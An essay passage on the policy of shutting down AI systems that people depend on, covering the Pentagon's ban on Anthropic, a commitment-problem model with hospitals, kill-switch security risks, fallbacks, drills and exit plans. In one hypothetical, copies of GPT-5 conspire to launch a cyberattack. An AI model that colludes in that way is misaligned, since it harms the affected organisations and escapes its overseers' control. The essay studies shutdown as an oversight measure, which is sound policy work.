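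The courts split over the ban. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it during the lawsuit. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military supplies in wartime. The military's leaders represented its needs in that case, and the analysts who wanted to keep Claude were not represented separately. In August a California judge, Rita Lin, struck down a parallel designation under a different law. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it notice and a chance to respond, but she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means, according to MeriTalk.

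On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the main designation by two votes to one. It held that a hearing after the ban was enough and that the Pentagon could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business. Nobody has published a total for what the Pentagon spent rebuilding its software and lost in slower work.

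### The commitment problem

As more people depend on a system, shutting it down does more harm, so justifying a shutdown takes stronger evidence of danger. Officials may announce that they will shut down any dangerous system, but customers can see that the threat is becoming less credible, so they have less reason to pay for fallbacks, without which a shutdown does even more harm.

Suppose 100 hospitals use the same AI service. Shutting it down would cost each hospital $1 million without a fallback and $100,000 with one. Setting up a fallback costs $200,000. Then a fault appears that will do $60 million of harm to other people unless the service stops.

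If no hospital has a fallback, stopping the service costs 100 million dollars and leaving it on costs outsiders 60 million, so a regulator who compares the two figures leaves it on. The hospitals pay nothing. If every hospital has a fallback, a stop costs only 10 million and the regulator orders it. Adding 20 million for the fallbacks brings the total to 30 million, half as much as before, but the hospitals pay all of it.

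A hospital that prepares while the others do not has wasted its 200,000 dollars, because the regulator still won't order a stop. Once 45 hospitals have fallbacks, a stop costs 59.5 million, slightly less than the harm it prevents, so the regulator will order one. Each remaining hospital then has a good reason to prepare, since it would lose 300,000 instead of 1 million. It is therefore stable for either none or all of the hospitals to prepare, because each prepares only if it expects a stop. A rule that got about half the hospitals to prepare could be enough to persuade the rest to do the same.

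The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in 1977 with the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody build houses there, and may declare it will never pay for flood defences. But people know the government will protect the houses once enough of them are standing, so they build.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that leaders will be more willing to authorise an emergency shutdown if they know the harm is manageable. He also counts it as a form of loss of control when people depend so much on AI systems that they can't collectively decide to switch them off.

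The same pressure can also reverse a shutdown. Kim (2026), in *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, calls people's ability to keep a system off "reactivation resistance" and argues that habitual use weakens it. In Kim's study of 234 students in Singapore, habitual use predicted growing attachment, but this does not show that officials would switch a dangerous system back on. Kim also cites the Pentagon dispute as a stop that failed because the military merely changed suppliers, but the government wanted to change suppliers.

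The two AI cases give the theory mixed support. OpenAI's first attempt to withdraw GPT-4o failed within a day. The second succeeded after the company had built some of what users liked into newer models and most users had switched to them, which fits the theory that fallbacks make stops credible. But the Pentagon went through with its ban during a war, before replacements were ready. Leaders who want a stop badly enough can evidently impose one on reluctant users, at least when they can spread it over several months.

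### Banks too big to fail

Governments have long faced a similar problem with banks that are "too big to fail". A government may promise not to rescue such a bank, but it usually rescues the bank anyway because a collapse would hurt so many depositors and businesses. Lenders expect this, so they charge the largest banks less interest, which helps those banks grow even larger. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2014 that this advantage had recently been worth as much as $70 billion a year to American banks.

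The problem is worse for AI in two respects. Rescuing a bank takes public money, which voters notice, whereas officials can let a dangerous AI system run by doing nothing. Officials also have to decide what to do about a failing bank before it runs out of cash, but they can put off an AI shutdown indefinitely.

AI services are also easier to shut down than banks because officials can discuss and rehearse the shutdown in public. A rumour that an AI service may close sends customers looking for alternatives, as the June order against Anthropic reportedly did, and this makes a stop less harmful. Doing the same with a bank would be reckless, because a rumour of closure can start a run that brings the bank down.

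After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made the largest banks write plans for their own orderly failure. Credit Suisse had such a plan when it got into trouble in March 2023, but the Swiss authorities feared carrying it out would set off a wider crisis, so they arranged a takeover by UBS with state support instead. A written plan evidently does not make the threat to let a bank fail credible when the people in charge doubt the plan will work.

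### A switch that attackers could use

Some critics object that a shutdown power would endanger the infrastructure it is meant to protect. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes this objection in its title. If hospitals, airports and power companies all rely on a few models, and each model has a control that halts it everywhere, then a thief who steals the right credentials or an official who makes a mistake can halt them all. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio said that a switch could cause disruption and economic harm if someone triggered it too aggressively or without clear standards. A single error can spread that far. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and postponing hospital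 treatment.

Developers can already shut down models that run on their own servers. Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide in one evening, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o, when no kill switch law was in force. A law that required identity checks and tested procedures would probably make this power safer.

The objection is stronger for systems that run on the customer's computers. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no back door into the copies of Claude on national security systems. If the law had required Anthropic to be able to stop those copies remotely, the company would have had to build one, which an enemy might then have found. The customer should control the shutdown of such systems.

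National Law Review reads the D.C. Circuit's ruling as allowing the government to treat a software supplier as a supply chain risk merely because the supplier can cut off access, for instance when a customer doesn't pay. Under that reading, a developer that built a remote shutdown to satisfy one law could lose government contracts under another. To prevent that, Congress would have to exempt any shutdown capability it required.

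Developers can also limit what an attacker gains, for example by letting a single command stop only one region or one group of customers and requiring a second person's approval for anything wider. Fallbacks help more, because they reduce the damage whether the shutdown results from a lawful order, a theft, a mistake or a bankruptcy.

### Required fallbacks

Under a proposal called "safe fallback", regulators would require AI providers to have a tested way of switching customers to a weaker but more trustworthy model, or to something other than AI. The requirement is modeled on the one that hospitals have backup power. In the proposal's example, a company uses GPT-5 to watch for cyberattacks, and OpenAI receives credible reports that copies of GPT-5 are conspiring to launch one. OpenAI immediately sends the company's requests to GPT-4, rewording them to suit the older model, and the company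 puts human experts on call. OpenAI restores GPT-5 once it has fixed the problem.

The hardest question is what to fall back to, and the proposal mostly leaves it for later research. An older model from the same developer may share the newer one's flaws. It also doesn't help when the objection is to the developer, as at the Pentagon, or when the developer's servers are down. The developer may also have retired the older model, so a duty to provide fallbacks would sometimes require OpenAI to keep a model such as GPT-4o available after nearly everyone had stopped using it.

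Switching to another developer's model avoids these problems, but that developer may not have enough spare capacity. Suppose one developer handles half of all requests and its competitors are running at 80% of their capacity. If the first developer shuts down, the competitors can take on only a quarter of its work. The other three-quarters can't be handled, even if each customer's fallback plan is sensible on its own. Somebody has to decide beforehand that hospitals get the spare capacity before advertising agencies, much as electricity companies decide whom to cut off first in a shortage.

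Falling back on people works only if they still know how to do the job. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the clinics introduced it. Other changes at the clinics may have contributed to the drop, but a hospital should not assume its staff will be as good as they were before it bought the system.

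### Drills

A drill is the best way to find out whether *F* is three days. The hospital switches the system off at a quiet hour, works without it, and times how long the replacement takes to start. American hospitals already test their emergency generators in a similar way, running them under load every month. Regular drills also keep staff in practice. A successful drill also makes the threat of a shutdown more credible, because officials have seen that the hospital can cope.

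Few organisations seem ready for a shutdown. ITPro cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. The survey came from Kiteworks, which sells security software. It measured only whether they could stop an agent, which is easier than managing without one.

Drills carry some risk, because if the replacement fails during the test, patients are exposed to the harm the drill is meant to prevent. The hospital should start with one ward, keep the original system ready to switch back on, and extend the drill to other wards only if the first goes well. An organisation that considers even this limited drill too dangerous has learned that it can't safely lose the system.

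### Notice periods and exit plans

Notice suits planned retirements because the developer usually knows months ahead that it wants to withdraw a model, and the only cost of giving more warning is running the model for longer. Two weeks' notice was short for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had restored because users needed more time. A developer could set the notice period by asking customers for their *F* and *T* and checking the longest claims.

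In an emergency, giving notice before a shutdown lets the danger continue. The June order against Anthropic showed that the hospital that needs 68 hours' notice may get none. The more dangerous a system might become, the less the people who depend on it can count on a warning, so a hospital should arrange to manage without one.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, requires more than notice. A firm that relies on an outside computing service for an important function must have an exit plan that identifies alternatives and explains how to move the service and its data to them. The firm must test the plan and review it periodically. Its contract must also require the supplier to keep the service running during a transition period.

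That last protection works when the firm wants to leave or the contract ends. It fails when the supplier collapses or a government orders it to stop. DORA separately allows financial regulators, as a last resort, to make firms suspend their use of a critical supplier, but the regulators must give firms enough time to carry out their exit plans. That delay is reasonable if the supplier has weak security, but too long if an AI agent is moving money to thieves.

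Extending exit plans to hospitals, utilities and public agencies that use AI for essential work would be worthwhile. It would cost small organisations the most, and they are also the most likely to depend on the same few models. A shared fallback for all the clinics in a region, for example, would be cheaper than a separate one for each, provided it could serve them all at once.

### Partial service and limits on use

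Officials can partly avoid the conflict between giving customers notice and ending the danger quickly by leaving part of the service on. Suppose a service has 1,000 customers, including 10 hospitals that need 68 hours' notice. Delaying the shutdown for everyone adds 68,000 customer-hours of exposure to the fault, while delaying it only for the hospitals adds 680.

The hospitals' riskier functions could also be shut off first. The system might keep displaying drug records while a pharmacist approves every order. This helps only if the fault is in the functions that are shut off. It also offers little protection if a single running copy could do the damage, for example by breaking into other companies' computers.

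Where people would depend on a system for their safety and *F* is greater than *T*, the regulator could forbid its use until there is a faster fallback. The hospital in the example would have to cut *F* from 3 days to 4 hours before it could rely on the system. This is the surest remedy for the commitment problem because it acts before the dependence has grown. However, if the system is better than anything it replaces, patients would have to go without that better care in the meantime.

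A strict version of this rule would have kept the Argus II from everyone, because no fallback existed. Its patients were already blind, and many would presumably have chosen a few years of crude vision over none. A fairer test is whether losing the system would leave people worse off than if they had never had it. A hospital that has laid off its pharmacists would fail that test. An implant might pass if the patient understood the risk and surgeons could safely leave it in place or remove it.

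### Who speaks for dependants

The operator usually claims to speak for dependants and may know their needs best, but it also profits from keeping the system on. A hospital that failed to arrange a fallback can present its negligence as concern for its patients. Dependants who speak for themselves are not a representative sample. GPT-4o's admirers organised a campaign with a press release, while patients may not even know that their hospital uses a dose checker.

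When a health care business goes bankrupt in the United States, the court normally appoints a patient care ombudsman, who monitors the quality of care and represents the patients' interests. The ombudsman has no stake in whether the business survives. A health regulator could appoint someone similar for a contested AI shutdown, preferably before any dispute begins, because 68 hours is not long enough to find a suitable person and explain the system to them.

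The representative would need reliable figures. Hospitals could register their *F* and *T* in advance, with the results of their latest drill. Officials might then ignore any larger figure that a hospital submitted only after a stop became likely. If a hospital failed to register, officials should still protect its patients and fine the hospital afterwards.

Whether an objection should delay a shutdown depends mainly on who is in danger while the system runs. When a company retires a product for commercial reasons, nobody is in danger, so people who depend on it should be able to get a delay. American telephone companies have generally needed permission from the Federal Communications Commission to discontinue a service, and their customers can object. A similar rule for AI companions would be excessive if it kept every old model running indefinitely, but companies could afford to keep each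 model running for a minimum period that users could ask a regulator to extend.

If the danger is mainly to the people who depend on the system, their wishes should count heavily, as patients' wishes do when they accept risky treatment. But their consent has to be informed, and it is doubtful that it is when their attachment to the system is part of the problem.

People who depend on a system can't consent to its risks on behalf of strangers. When the system threatens others, its dependants' objections should normally affect only how it is shut down: which functions go off first, who gets the spare capacity and which patients need someone at the bedside. The exception is when shutting it down would do more harm than leaving it on. If switching off a dose checker tonight would probably kill more people than leaving it on until pharmacists arrive in the morning, officials should wait until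 then.
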